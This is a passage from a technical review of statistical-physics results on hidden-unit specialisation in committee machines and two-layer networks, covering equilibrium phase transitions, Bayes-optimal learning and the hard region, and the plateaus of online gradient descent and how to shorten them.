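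These numbers are overlaps between the student's weight vectors $w_i$ and the teacher's weight vectors $w_j^*$, all scaled to length $\sqrt d$. They form an $M\times M$ overlap matrix with entries $w_i\cdot w_j^*/d$. Most calculations assume that the matrix contains only two different values: $R$, the overlap of a student unit with the teacher unit it is matched to, and $S$, its overlap with each of the others. The order parameter for specialisation is

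$$\Delta=R-S.$$

When $\Delta=0$, each student unit resembles all the teacher units equally. When $\Delta=1$, each student unit coincides with one teacher unit.

The calculations find the typical value of $\Delta$ for a student whose weights are drawn at random with probability proportional to $e^{-\beta E}$, where $E$ is half the squared error summed over the training examples and $\beta$ is the inverse temperature. A small $\beta$ means noisy training that allows large errors. The same distribution is the Bayesian posterior for labels with Gaussian noise of variance $1/\beta$, if the prior is uniform over weight vectors of the chosen length.

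Weight settings with the same overlaps have nearly the same probability, so we can group them by overlap. The probability of a group is proportional to $e^{dF}$, where $F$ is an entropy, which measures how many weight settings have those overlaps, minus a penalty for their training error. Since $d$ is large, the group with the highest $F$ has almost all the probability. This highest value is the free entropy, and the overlaps that attain it are the typical outcome. (Physicists often minimise the negative, the free energy.) Far more weight settings are unspecialised than specialised, so with few examples, when the entropy matters most, the typical outcome is unspecialised. The penalty grows with the number of examples until the lower training error from specialising outweighs the loss of entropy.

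### Sigmoid units

A soft committee machine is a committee machine with smooth activation functions. In *Phase transitions in soft-committee machines* (1998), Biehl, Schlösser and Ahr calculated its behaviour for $\varphi(z)=\mathrm{erf}(z/\sqrt2)$, which resembles tanh. They worked in the high-temperature limit, where $\beta$ is small and the number of examples is correspondingly large. In this limit, only the product $\beta\alpha/M$ matters. The network has $dM$ adjustable weights, so $\alpha/M$ is the number of examples per weight.

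The table gives the values of $\beta\alpha/M$ at which the behaviour changes.

| Hidden units | Specialised state first exists | Specialised state becomes typical | Unspecialised state loses stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23.7 | 23.7 | 23.7 |
| 5 | 44.3 | 46.6 | 62.8 |
| very many | 61.0 | 69.1 | about $4\pi M$ |

With two units the transition is continuous, so $\Delta$ is zero up to the threshold and then grows as the square root of the distance from it. With three or more units $\Delta$ jumps. A five-unit student at $\beta\alpha/M=55$ is typically specialised, but an unspecialised student is still locally stable, because any small change in its overlaps lowers its probability.

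In a wide layer, specialisation becomes typical at about $69\,dM/\beta$ examples, where $d$ is the input dimension, $M$ the width and $\beta$ the inverse temperature. The unspecialised state persists until about $4\pi dM^2/\beta$ examples, which is 18 times as many for a layer of 100 units.

The difference between two units and three has a simple cause. With two units, exchanging $R$ and $S$ only renumbers the teacher's units, so the free energy is the same at $\Delta$ and $-\Delta$. It therefore has no $\Delta^3$ term. With more units this exchange is not a renumbering, and a cubic term can appear. For a wide layer the free energy per unit, apart from a constant, is

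$$g(\Delta)=\frac{\beta\alpha}{M}\,\varepsilon(\Delta)-\tfrac12\ln(1-\Delta^2),\qquad \varepsilon(\Delta)=\frac13-\frac{1-\Delta}{\pi}-\frac2\pi\arcsin\frac\Delta2,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the generalisation error, half the mean squared error on new inputs. For small $\Delta$, the logarithm costs $\Delta^2/2$, while the error falls by only $\Delta^3/(24\pi)$. A small enough $\Delta$ therefore never pays, however many examples there are per weight. The student can lower its free energy only by a large step, and at the threshold of 69.1 $\Delta$ jumps from zero to about 0.76.

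The unspecialised units of a wide student differ from one another. Their overlaps with each other are close to zero, and each has an overlap of about $1/M$ with every teacher unit. The student matches the teacher only in the direction of the sum of its weight vectors. That already gives a good fit with sigmoid units, because they are nearly linear for small inputs. The generalisation error is $1/3-1/\pi\approx0.015$, so the mean squared error is 9% of the variance of the teacher's output.

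Biehl and colleagues' result is exact in the limit $\beta\to0$ if, as they assume, the overlap matrix has only two distinct values. They tested this assumption by simulating networks with 50 inputs at the moderate inverse temperature $\beta=0.8$. As the theory predicts, the distribution of overlaps had one peak when $\beta\alpha/M$ was small and two peaks when it was large, both with two hidden units and with four.

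Ahr, Biehl and Urbanczik, in *Statistical Physics and Practical Training of Soft-Committee Machines*, used the replica method to extend the calculation for wide layers to all temperatures. The free entropy requires the average of $\ln Z$ over random training sets, where $Z$ is the sum of $e^{-\beta E}$ over all weight settings. This average is hard to calculate. The average of $Z^p$ for a whole number $p$, which describes $p$ copies of the student with the same data, is much easier. The replica method calculates it for whole $p$, extends the formula to fractional $p$ and lets $p$ go to zero. Neither the extension nor the exchange of limits that it needs has a general proof. Ahr and colleagues also assumed replica symmetry, which means that all pairs of copies are equivalent.

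They found the same abrupt transition at every temperature. In the limit of error-free training ($\beta\to\infty$), the error drops to zero at exactly one example per weight, but the unspecialised state stays locally stable for any fixed number of examples per weight.

To check whether this matters for practical training, Ahr and colleagues ran stochastic gradient descent on networks with 150 inputs and ten hidden units, using five examples per weight. Training stalled for long periods. At learning rates up to about 2, the training and generalisation errors during these stalls were close to the calculated curves for specialised and unspecialised states. Larger learning rates gave higher errors and strongly correlated hidden units. The calculation describes the states in which training stalls but not how long the stalls last, which requires calculating the dynamics.

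### ReLU units

The abrupt transition depends on the activation function. Afanah and Rosenow (2026), in *Continuous Specialization Transition in the Soft Committee Machine with ReLU Activation*, repeated the replica calculation for wide layers of ReLU units and found that specialisation starts continuously, at

$$\frac{\alpha}{M}=\frac{2\pi}{\beta}+\frac{\pi-2}{2}.$$

Beyond this threshold, $\Delta$ grows as the square root of the distance from it. In the limit of error-free training, the threshold is 0.57 examples per weight. At high temperature it is $\beta\alpha/M=2\pi\approx6.3$, compared with 69.1 for sigmoid units. The comparison is fair because the teacher's output has almost the same variance in the two models (0.34 and 0.33).

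The two results follow from one formula. For Gaussian inputs, any activation function splits into a constant, a linear part, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on, which are uncorrelated with one another (the Hermite expansion). If $c_\ell$ is the variance of the part of order $\ell$, the generalisation error of a wide student in these calculations is

$$\varepsilon(\Delta)=\sum_{\ell\ge2}c_\ell\,(1-\Delta^\ell).$$

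The linear part is missing because the sum of the weight vectors already determines it. ReLU has a quadratic part, with $c_2=1/(4\pi)$, so a small $\Delta$ reduces the error by an amount proportional to $\Delta^2$. The entropy cost is also proportional to $\Delta^2$, and with enough examples the reduction in error outweighs it even at small $\Delta$. Odd functions such as erf and tanh have no quadratic part, so for them the reduction is only proportional to $\Delta^3$ at small $\Delta$. A linear unit has no parts above order one, so specialisation gains nothing at any sample size. This agrees with the zero curvature of linear units in the exact calculation.

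An unspecialised ReLU student also fits much worse. Its mean squared error is 53% of the variance of the teacher's output, so specialisation can reduce the error by more.

Afanah and Rosenow assume replica symmetry and a two-valued overlap matrix, but did not test whether the solution remains stable when either assumption is relaxed. At high temperature, their threshold agrees with an earlier calculation that did not use replicas. The result describes typical states of a student at a fixed temperature, not the course of training.

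### Optimal learning and the hard region

In these calculations the student draws its weights at random at a chosen temperature. A different question is how well any method could do with the same data. Aubin, Maillard and colleagues (2018), in *The committee machine*, answered it for a teacher whose hidden units and output both use the sign function:

$$y=\mathrm{sign}\Big[\sum_{j=1}^{M}\mathrm{sign}(w_j^*\cdot x)\Big].$$

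The teacher's weights are independent draws from one distribution, which the student uses as its prior. The prior is therefore homogeneous and correct, so averaging over the exact posterior gives the lowest possible error.

With two units and Gaussian weights, specialisation starts at a sample ratio of $\alpha\approx2.04$. Below this threshold, even optimal learning gives the same estimate for both weight vectors, so the student can find only the average direction of the teacher's units. Above it, the two estimates separate continuously and the error falls quickly.

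Aubin and colleagues compared the calculation with approximate message passing (AMP), a simplified form of belief propagation for large random problems. For each input, their version stores a mean vector and an $M\times M$ covariance matrix for its $M$ weights to the hidden units, so it can represent some dependence between units, which a factorised approximation cannot. They ran it from random starting values on ten problems with 10,000 inputs. It always converged, and the results agreed closely with the calculation.

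When the teacher's two weight vectors contain only the values 1 and −1, the data determine them exactly from $\alpha\approx1.54$, which makes perfect prediction possible. AMP starts to specialise at 1.58 but reaches zero error only at 1.99.

In wide layers this gap becomes very large. With Gaussian weights, a specialised solution first exists at $\alpha\approx7.17M$ and becomes optimal at $\alpha\approx7.65M$. Until then, the student misclassifies about 28% of new inputs. This error drops abruptly at the threshold and then falls as about $1.25M/\alpha$ for larger $\alpha$, which gives 2.5% with 50 examples per weight.

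AMP stays at 0.28 throughout this regime. Its updates in effect climb the function whose highest point gives the optimal solution, but they stop at the first local maximum, and the unspecialised solution is still one. Each iteration replaces a small $\Delta$ by a multiple of $\Delta^2$, and the multiplier depends on $\alpha/M$. With a multiplier of 10, for example, a difference of 0.01 becomes 0.001, then 0.00001. The data contain no information that would amplify a small difference directly, because the sign function is odd and its quadratic part is therefore zero.

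This argument neglects terms of relative size $1/M$, which could amplify small differences once $\alpha$ is comparable to $M^2$. Aubin and colleagues showed that AMP remains stuck as long as $\alpha$ is much smaller than $M^2$, but they did not prove that the unspecialised state becomes unstable when $\alpha$ is comparable to $M^2$, or at what multiple of $M^2$ this would happen. For a layer of 100 units with 10,000 inputs, about 7.7 million examples are enough in principle, whereas AMP needs at least on the order of 100 million.

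Aubin and colleagues use the term "hard region" for the range in which good predictions are possible but AMP fails. They take this failure as strong evidence that no efficient algorithm succeeds there, based on the conjecture that AMP is the best polynomial-time algorithm for problems of this type. The calculation covers only AMP, so it does not prove that every other efficient algorithm fails.

The calculations also confirm that linear hidden units never specialise. For these units, the data term of the free entropy depends on the overlap matrix only through the sum of its entries, whatever function is applied to the network's output. The best solution then has all entries equal for every $\alpha$.

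### What the proof needs: a symmetry-breaking term

Under a homogeneous prior, such as the one here, every unit has exactly the same posterior mean. A specialised solution appears to contradict this, but the proof shows how the contradiction disappears as the dimension goes to infinity.

Their main theorem concerns the free entropy. With $q$ for the overlap matrix and $r$ for an auxiliary matrix of the same size, it states that

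$$\lim_{d\to\infty}\frac1d\,\mathbb E\ln Z=\sup_r\inf_q\Big\{\psi(r)+\alpha\Psi(q)-\tfrac12\mathrm{Tr}(rq)\Big\}.$$

The function $\psi$ is the free entropy of a small problem, estimating the $M$ weights attached to one input from a noisy observation. $\Psi$ is the free entropy of another small problem, learning about the $M$ hidden sums from one label. Physicists had obtained this formula with the replica method in the 1990s. Aubin and colleagues proved it by gradually transforming the full problem into the two small ones. Their proof assumes that a certain sum of derivatives is never negative, which they did not prove. The equations that track AMP's overlaps from one iteration to the next have a separate, rigorous proof.

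Relabelling the hidden units does not change the free entropy, so the theorem does not by itself determine which student unit matches which teacher unit. For their result on the overlap matrix, Aubin and colleagues add what they call side information, a very noisy observation of each teacher weight, labelled with the unit it belongs to. Each observation equals $\sqrt\varepsilon\,w^*$ plus noise of variance 1, where $\varepsilon$ is the signal strength. The proof that the overlap matrix settles at the value from the formula requires $\varepsilon > 0$, although $\varepsilon$ may be arbitrarily small.

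Side information is effectively an inhomogeneous prior, because combining the observations with the homogeneous prior gives each unit's weights a slightly different starting distribution. A signal that gives almost no information about any single weight can still be enough to tell the units apart, because the evidence accumulates over all inputs. For two independent units with weights of variance 1, the correct labelling has a log-likelihood about $2\varepsilon d$ higher than the swapped one. With $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $d=10{,}000$ inputs, the difference is 200, so the swapped copy has practically no probability.

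Specialisation depends on the order of the two limits. If $\varepsilon$ is zero from the start, the posterior always gives all $M!$ labellings equal probability. Above the threshold, if $d$ goes to infinity first and $\varepsilon$ to zero afterwards, one labelling remains, which physicists call spontaneous symmetry breaking. Below the threshold, the side information has no effect in this limit, and the units stay alike because the data do not separate them.

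The proof requires the student and the teacher to have the same number of units. Aubin and colleagues conjecture that extra student units would not reduce AMP's error, but their proof does not easily extend to that case.

### Two units without labels

The same competition between symmetry and data occurs when the examples have no labels. Hou, Wong and Huang (2019), in *Minimal model of permutation symmetry in unsupervised learning*, studied a restricted Boltzmann machine, a network that assigns a probability to each data vector, with two hidden units. Its entries and weights are all 1 or −1, and the probability of a vector $x$ is proportional to

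$$\cosh\!\Big(\frac{\beta\,w_1\cdot x}{\sqrt d}\Big)\cosh\!\Big(\frac{\beta\,w_2\cdot x}{\sqrt d}\Big).$$

Exchanging the two units only reorders the product. The learner has to infer the weights from vectors generated by such a model. Hou and co-authors found that learning proceeds in stages. With enough data, the inferred weights first become correlated with the true ones, and with more data the permutation symmetry between the units breaks. They also found that correlation between the true weight vectors reduces the data needed for the first stage.

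The covariance of the data shows why. If $c=w_1\cdot w_2/d$ is the overlap of the two true vectors, the product of the two cosh factors is half the sum of a term for $w_1+w_2$ and one for $w_1-w_2$. The variance of the data along the two directions exceeds 1 by

$$\beta^2(1\pm c)\,\big(1\pm\tanh(\beta^2c)\big),$$

with plus signs for the sum and minus signs for the difference. By a standard result on random matrices, an excess variance $s$ becomes visible in the sample covariance once $\alpha>1/s^2$. For $\beta=1$ and uncorrelated units, this requires $\alpha>1$. With $c=0.3$, the sum direction is visible from $\alpha\approx0.35$, and the difference only from about 4.1.

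Learning the sum makes both units alike, so the difference must also be learned to distinguish them. Restricting the weights to 1 and −1 provides further information, so the full posterior can separate the units with less data than the covariance alone would require. In this model, as with labelled data, learning the average of the features takes less data than learning the features themselves.

### Hidden layers as wide as the input

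Aubin and colleagues' results hold when the number of units is much smaller than the input dimension $d$. Two 2025 papers by the physicist Jean Barbier and co-workers treat layers whose width is a fixed fraction of $d$, so the number of weights is of order $d^2$. The number of examples $n$ must then also grow as $d^2$, so the natural scale is $n/d^2$ instead of $n/d$.

Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal generalisation and learning transition in extensive-width shallow neural networks near interpolation*, found two phases in such layers. With little data, the student learns certain combinations of the teacher's weights but none of the teacher's units. They call this phase universal, because the error depends only on the mean and variance of the weight distribution. With more data, the student's units align with the teacher's. For ReLU units, Gaussian weights and a layer half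 as wide as the input, they place this transition at $n/d^2\approx5.54$, or about 11 examples per weight.

In the universal phase, the network mainly learns the entries of $\sum_j v_j w_jw_j^\top$, where $v_j$ is the outgoing weight of unit $j$. This matrix determines the quadratic part of the network's output. The parts of order three and above require the individual weight vectors, and these parts act as noise until the units specialise.

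A purely quadratic activation function has no parts of degree above two. With equal outgoing weights, any rotation $W\to OW$ also leaves the output unchanged. A Gaussian prior has the same symmetry, so the posterior density is the same for the teacher's units and any rotated mixture of them, and specialisation never occurs. Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical mechanics of extensive-width Bayesian neural networks near interpolation*, explain that a little side information does not help because the logarithm of the volume of the rotations is of order $d^2$, the same order as the free entropy. The logarithm of the number of relabellings, $\ln M!$, is only of order $d\ln d$ and has no effect on the limit.

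If the weights are restricted to 1 and −1, the prior excludes almost all rotations. Only relabellings and sign changes remain, and units with a quadratic activation function can then specialise. A homogeneous prior can therefore help or hinder specialisation depending on its shape.

The rotations may also explain why the ReLU transition is abrupt in these wide layers but continuous in Afanah and Rosenow's calculation. Their model assumes that $M$ is much smaller than $d$, so the rotations' roughly $M^2/2$ degrees of freedom are negligible beside the $Md$ weights, and even a small advantage of aligned units is enough to favour alignment. When $M$ is proportional to $d$, the two numbers are comparable. A student can then learn the quadratic part through rotated mixtures, and alignment is favoured only if its gain on the higher-order parts outweighs the loss of rotational freedom.

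The evidence for these formulas is numerical. Barbier and colleagues combine the replica method with integrals over large random matrices and do not expect the result to be exact. For quadratic units with Gaussian weights, their theory can wrongly predict specialisation, although its free entropy is within 1% of the correct value and the wrong prediction may be due to numerical error. For ReLU and tanh(2x) units, the predictions agree well with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which samples from the posterior by simulating motion through weight space.

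These simulations also tested whether algorithms could find the specialised state. For ReLU units with equal outgoing weights, sampling that started at the teacher's weights stayed in the specialised state, while sampling that started at random weights stayed in the universal one. The optimiser Adam also ended near the universal error. In other cases, sampling and Adam found the specialised state, but the time they took grew exponentially with $d$. For outgoing weights drawn from a Gaussian, the results did not settle whether the specialised state is hard to find.

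### Stronger features first

Hidden units are no longer interchangeable when their outgoing weights differ. The labels depend more strongly on unit $j$ when $|v_j|$ is larger, and Barbier and colleagues found that the units with the largest $|v_j|$ specialise first. In one example the outgoing weights took the values $\pm3/\sqrt5$ and $\pm1/\sqrt5$, and the overlaps rose in two steps, first for the units with the larger $|v_j|$. If the outgoing weights have a continuous distribution, there is an infinite sequence of transitions. When they are all equal, almost all units specialise together.

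Nguyen and Barbier (2026), in *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks*, derive a condition for each unit separately. They consider activation functions without a quadratic part, such as tanh, and labels with noise of variance $\nu$. Unit $j$ is recoverable if

$$\frac{\alpha\,v_j^2}{\nu+\varepsilon}>\lambda,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the student's current optimal error and $\lambda$ depends only on the activation function. Unlearned units contribute to $\varepsilon$ and so act as extra noise for the rest. Each newly learned unit reduces this noise and makes the next one easier to recover. Because the quadratic part is missing, each overlap jumps from zero to a finite value, as in the sigmoid committee machine.

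If the outgoing weights fall off as a power law, $v_j\propto j^{-b}$ with $b>\tfrac12$, the number of recoverable units $M_c$ grows as $\alpha^{1/(2b)}$ until the student has learned them all. For $b=1$, four times as many examples double $M_c$. The error is proportional to $M_c/\alpha$, which has the same form as Aubin and colleagues' $1.25M/\alpha$ but counts only the recoverable units.

Nguyen and Barbier tested this in practice with a teacher of 100 tanh(2x) units, 200 inputs and $b=1$. At two examples per weight, a student trained with Adam did better with fewer units than the teacher had, and its error increased beyond a critical width. They attribute the increase to overfitting by the extra units, which fit directions the data cannot determine.

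The derivation uses the cavity method, which adds one unit at a time and assumes that its effect on the others is simple. It needs the overlaps between non-matching units to be small, which Nguyen and Barbier prove for equal outgoing weights and assume otherwise. Their simulations of the posterior agree with the predicted overlaps, but the simulations started with the recoverable units already set to the teacher's weights. They therefore confirm that the specialised state exists and is stable, but don't test whether a learner that starts with interchangeable units would reach it.

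## Calculations of training dynamics: the plateau before units specialise

Equilibrium calculations do not show how long training takes to reach a specialised state when the units start out nearly alike, so physicists also calculate how the weights change during training. In the standard case the error falls quickly, then stays level for a long time while all the units compute nearly the same function, and falls again once they specialise. The length of this plateau depends on how much the units differed when training began.

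### Equations for online learning

In online learning, stochastic gradient descent uses each training example for one step and then discards it. Zhou, Barbier and Goldt (2026), in *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks*, note that this is close to current practice for large language models, whose training uses most of the text only once or twice. Online learning also simplifies the mathematics, because a fresh example is independent of the current weights. Training that reuses examples requires much more complicated equations, as Gabrié, Ganguli and colleagues (2023) point out in *Neural networks*.

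The usual model is a committee machine with $M$ hidden units and activation function $\varphi(z)=\mathrm{erf}(z/\sqrt2)$, which learns from a teacher of the same kind. The teacher's weight vectors $w_n^*$ have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. The $d$ entries of each input $x$ are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. Write $h_i=w_i\cdot x$ for the weighted sums of the student's units and $y_n=w_n^*\cdot x$ for those of the teacher's. One example changes the student's weights by

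$$w_i\to w_i+\frac{\eta}{d}\,\delta_i\,x,\qquad \delta_i=\varphi'(h_i)\Big[\sum_n\varphi(y_n)-\sum_j\varphi(h_j)\Big].$$

The calculation tracks only the inner products $R_{in}=w_i\cdot w_n^*$ and $Q_{ik}=w_i\cdot w_k$, which are overlaps without the normalisation. Taking the inner product of the update with $w_n^*$ shows that one example changes $R_{in}$ by $\eta\,\delta_i y_n/d$. Each change is tiny when $d$ is large, so the randomness of individual examples averages out. With $\alpha$ for the number of examples so far divided by $d$, the overlaps obey

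$$\frac{dR_{in}}{d\alpha}=\eta\langle\delta_i y_n\rangle,\qquad \frac{dQ_{ik}}{d\alpha}=\eta\langle\delta_i h_k+\delta_k h_i\rangle+\eta^2\langle\delta_i\delta_k\rangle.$$

The angle brackets denote averages over inputs, and the $\eta^2$ term comes from the noise of single-example gradients. The sums $h_i$ and $y_n$ are jointly Gaussian and their covariances are the overlaps, so the right-hand sides depend only on $R$ and $Q$. For three student and three teacher units, 15 equations replace the updates of the $3d$ weights.

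Physicists derived these equations in the 1990s without a full proof. Goldt, Advani and colleagues (2019) gave a proof in *Dynamics of stochastic gradient descent for two-layer neural networks*. Over any fixed stretch of training, up to $\alpha=T$, the expected distance between the true overlaps and the solution of the equations is at most $C(T)/\sqrt d$. The proof requires Gaussian inputs, a fixed number of hidden units, and a bounded activation function with bounded derivatives, which rules out ReLU. The constant $C(T)$ doesn't depend on $d$ but can increase with $T$, so the guarantee may be weak for a very long plateau. In practice the agreement is good. With 784 inputs and a four-unit teacher, for example, the error in a single training run lay almost on the calculated curve.

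### Fast drop, plateau and escape

*Dynamics of On-Line Gradient Descent Learning for Multilayer Neural Networks* (Saad and Solla, 1995) solves the equations for three student units, three teacher units and a learning rate of 0.1. The error drops fast at first, because every student unit moves towards the sum of the teacher's weight vectors and so learns the linear part of the teacher's output.

The student then arrives near a symmetric fixed point. For small learning rates, all its units have the weights

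$$w_i=R^*\sum_n w_n^*,\qquad R^*=\frac{1}{\sqrt{M(2M-1)}}.$$

With three units, $R^*$ is 0.26, and each student vector makes the same angle with all three teacher vectors. The generalisation error is

$$\varepsilon^*=\frac M\pi\Big[\frac\pi6-M\arcsin\frac1{2M}\Big],$$

which is 0.0203 for $M=3$. The mean squared error is twice that, or about 4% of the variance of the teacher's output. For wide layers the figure rises to 4.5%, exactly half of the 9% that an unspecialised student has at equilibrium. The equilibrium calculation holds each student vector at the teacher's length, so the nonlinear parts of the student's own units add to the error. In online learning the vectors can be short, and short vectors make sigmoid units nearly linear. Biehl and colleagues nevertheless regard the equilibrium transitions as counterparts of the plateaus, since both result from the same symmetry.

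The fixed point is unstable. Saad and Solla found a growing deviation in which a student unit's overlap with one teacher unit increases by $r$ while its overlaps with the other teacher units fall by $r/(M-1)$. To first order this deviation doesn't change the error, so the error curve looks flat even while the units are separating. Once $r$ is large enough, each student unit aligns with a different teacher unit and the error falls exponentially to zero.

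At realistic learning rates, the units on the plateau are not quite identical. Gradient noise keeps adding small components to their weight vectors that are orthogonal to all the teacher vectors and differ from unit to unit. These components raise the error on the plateau. A higher learning rate therefore gives a shorter plateau at a higher error, until the learning rate becomes too large for the student to reach the teacher's solution.

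### How long the escape takes

Near an unstable symmetric state, a small difference $s_0$ between units grows exponentially, as $s(t)=s_0e^{\gamma t}$. Solving for the time it needs to reach size $s$ gives

$$t\approx\frac1\gamma\ln\frac{s}{s_0}.$$

In the two-unit quadratic example, the curvature along the unstable axis is $-16/3$, so $\gamma=16/3$. A difference of $10^{-3}$ then takes 0.86 time units to grow to 0.1. A difference of $10^{-6}$, a thousand times smaller, takes 2.16, about two and a half times as long.

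For the online equations, time is $t=\eta\alpha$. Saad and Solla's calculation gives the time constant $\tau=1/\gamma$ of the escape:

$$\tau=\frac{\pi}{2M}(2M-1)^{1/2}(2M+1)^{3/2}.$$

This is 21.7 for three units and close to $2\pi M$ for wide layers. It is proportional to $M$ in wide layers because, for sigmoid units, part of the pull of a student unit towards a teacher unit is proportional to the square of their overlap. When the overlap is $R^*+r$, its square exceeds that of $R^*$ by about $2R^*r$, so $r$ grows at a rate proportional to $R^*$. In a wide layer the shared direction is spread over many teacher vectors, so $R^*$ and the growth rate of $r$ both fall as $1/M$.

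With a learning rate of 0.1 and three units, the time constant is 217 examples per input dimension. The table gives the resulting estimates of how long a difference in overlaps takes to reach 0.1.

| Initial difference | Number of inputs that gives it by chance | Examples per input dimension |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{-2}$ | $10^4$ | 500 |
| $10^{-3}$ | $10^6$ | 1,000 |
| $10^{-12}$ | $10^{24}$ | 5,500 |

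The second column uses the chance overlap of about $1/\sqrt d$ between independent vectors. The delay therefore increases with $\tfrac12\ln d$, and each tenfold increase in the number of inputs adds 250 examples per input dimension. Saad and Solla drew their initial overlaps from the range between 0 and $10^{-12}$, so their plateau is much longer than that of a randomly initialised network of any practical size.

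Biehl, Riegler and Wöhler analysed the plateau's length in 1996. Their formula multiplies the time constant of the escape by a factor that depends on the variances of the initial weights. Worschech and Rosenow (2024) build on this formula in *Analyzing Neural Scaling Laws in Two-Layer Networks with Power-Law Data Spectra*. Richert, Worschech and Rosenow (2021) checked the dependence on the initial overlaps numerically in *Soft Mode in the Dynamics of Over-realizable On-line Learning*. Because the escape is exponential, the length increases in proportion to minus the logarithm of the overlaps' variance. The 2021 paper describes the length as inversely proportional to the logarithm, but that can't be meant literally, since it would make the plateau shorter for more symmetric starts.

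Richert and colleagues also gave the student more units than the teacher and divided its output by the number of units. The plateau's height did not change, but its length increased in proportion to the student's width. This increase comes mostly from dividing the output, which also divides the effective learning rate. The curves for different widths coincided once the researchers raised the learning rate to compensate. After the plateau, the student units specialised in groups. With four student units and two teacher units, two student units matched each teacher unit.

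Two student vectors can have the same length and the same overlap with every teacher vector and still point in different directions. Barber, Saad and Sollich (1996) note in *Finite-size effects in on-line learning of multilayer neural networks* that the averaged equations never leave the symmetric state when the overlaps start out perfectly symmetric. A real network does leave it, because it has finitely many inputs and the random examples push the overlaps off their average course by an amount of order $\sqrt{\eta/d}$. These fluctuations supply the $s_0$ that was missing at the start. A network that starts near symmetry follows the averaged equations less closely. In a test with two student units and one teacher unit, keeping the finite-size correction to the error below 10% took about $25\eta$ inputs when the start was clearly asymmetric and about $50{,}000\eta$ when it was nearly symmetric.

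### When small differences die out

These results require a positive $\gamma$. At an attractive symmetric state, such as Fukumizu and Amari's trap with two copies of the best single unit, differences shrink exponentially. With the sign of the curvature reversed in the example above, a difference of 0.1 would fall to $10^{-3}$ in the same 0.86 time units. Slightly unequal initial weights then don't lead the units to specialise. The units must start far enough apart to be outside the symmetric state's basin of attraction.

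*Noise-induced degeneration in online learning* (2020) analyses Fukumizu and Amari's model while keeping the randomness of the examples instead of averaging over it. The states with identical units have attracting regions, and the noise can cause a strong plateau that deterministic gradient descent doesn't show. Two units that receive the same random examples synchronise, as two systems driven by the same irregular force can. But noise can also help training escape such a trap, as the exact arguments showed, and the escape is fastest at an intermediate noise level.

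### What shortens the plateau

The length of the plateau depends strongly on the distribution of the inputs. Worschech and Rosenow replaced the uniform input variance with variances that differ between directions and fall off as a power law, as they tend to in real data. With two student and two teacher units and 1,024 inputs, the plateau became shorter as the number of distinct variances increased, until it disappeared. However, learning finished more slowly, because the error then fell as a power law instead of exponentially.

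Shrinking all the inputs has the opposite effect. *Data-Dependence of Plateau Phenomenon in Learning with Neural Network* (2020) finds that the plateau rapidly becomes longer and lower as the input variance decreases, and that its length grows faster than the inverse of the variance. Small inputs keep sigmoid units in their nearly linear range, where the curvature that separates units is close to zero. Some researchers have reported no plateau when training on the handwritten digits of MNIST, but a long, low plateau would be easy to miss.

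A more direct remedy is to treat the units unequally. Barber and colleagues added a penalty to the loss that increases when a unit's weight vector is longer than that of the unit before it in a fixed order. Relabelling the units changes this penalty, so identical units receive different updates. In their test with two student units and one teacher unit, the student no longer went through a symmetric phase and the error converged much faster. The penalty does harm if the weight vectors in the correct solution have equal lengths, because it keeps pushing those lengths apart. Barber and colleagues suggest weakening it as training converges.

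Natural gradient descent treats all the hidden units alike but changes the size of the steps. It multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly each change in the weights alters the network's output. Amari (1998), in *Natural Gradient Works Efficiently in Learning*, suggested that this might remove or lessen the plateau.

The reason is visible for two nearly identical units. Changing the difference $s$ between them barely affects the output, so the Fisher matrix is very small in that direction, of order $s^2$, and its inverse is large. The ordinary gradient is of order $s$, which makes the natural gradient of order $1/s$. Then $s^2$ grows at a constant rate, and the time to reach a given size hardly depends on where $s$ started. In the quadratic example, ideal natural gradient flow obeys

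$$s^2\approx\tfrac12\big(1-e^{-t}\big)$$

for any tiny initial difference. It reaches $s=0.1$ after 0.02 time units, whether the start was $10^{-3}$ or $10^{-6}$. (Time units for the two methods are not comparable, but the disappearance of the logarithm is real.) If $s$ is exactly zero, the Fisher matrix has no inverse and the rule gives no reason to move the units in different directions, so natural gradient still needs some initial difference.

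Steps of order $1/s$ are dangerous when the gradient is noisy, and a finite learning rate restores part of the plateau. *Natural gradient descent for on-line learning* (Rattray, Saad and Amari, 1998) applied the overlap equations to natural gradient descent, and *Analysis of Natural Gradient Descent for Multilayer Neural Networks* derives scaling laws for the best possible learning rates. The plateau is much shorter than for ordinary gradient descent, and its length grows as $M^2$ instead of $M^{8/3}$. Going from 10 to 100 units lengthens it by a factor of 100 instead of about 460.

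These exponents are consistent with the escape formula. For ordinary gradient descent, the best learning rate on the plateau falls as $M^{-5/3}$, so the time constant, $2\pi M$ divided by the learning rate, grows as $M^{8/3}$. For natural gradient descent, the best learning rate falls as $M^{-2}$, which accounts for the whole $M^2$ because the escape rate itself no longer depends on the width.

Natural gradient descent may help most when the teacher's units resemble each other. Inoue, Park and Okada, in *On-Line Learning Theory of Soft Committee Machines with Correlated Hidden Units*, found that ordinary gradient descent takes longer to break the symmetry as the correlation between the teacher's weight vectors increases, whereas natural gradient descent has no plateau at any correlation in the limit of a low learning rate. The practical obstacle is the computation required for the Fisher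 information matrix, which has a row and a column for every weight in the network.

### Layers as wide as the input

The overlap equations work for a fixed number of hidden units. When the width $M$ grows in proportion to $d$, the number of overlaps grows too, so a few equations are no longer enough. Zhou and colleagues instead track the distribution of the overlaps. They assume that the overlaps are jointly Gaussian until the units specialise. Simulations support this assumption, but Zhou and colleagues do not prove it. In their model, the student and teacher have the same width, and all outgoing weights are equal and fixed.

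The student then learns the terms of the Hermite expansion in order. It learns the linear part of the teacher's output after a number of examples of order $d/\eta$ and the quadratic part after order $d^2/\eta$. At that point the weight matrices satisfy $W^\top W=W^{*\top}W^*$, where the rows of $W^*$ are the teacher's weight vectors. The student has found the teacher's weights up to a rotation that mixes the units, as in the universal phase of the equilibrium calculation. The student's units differ from each other on this plateau, but each has only a small, random overlap with any teacher unit.

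As at equilibrium, specialisation comes from the parts of order three and above. Let $q$ be the order of the first of these parts that the activation function has, which is 3 for tanh and 4 for ReLU. An overlap $\omega$ between a student unit and a teacher unit then grows as

$$\frac{d\omega}{dt}\propto\omega^{q-1}.$$

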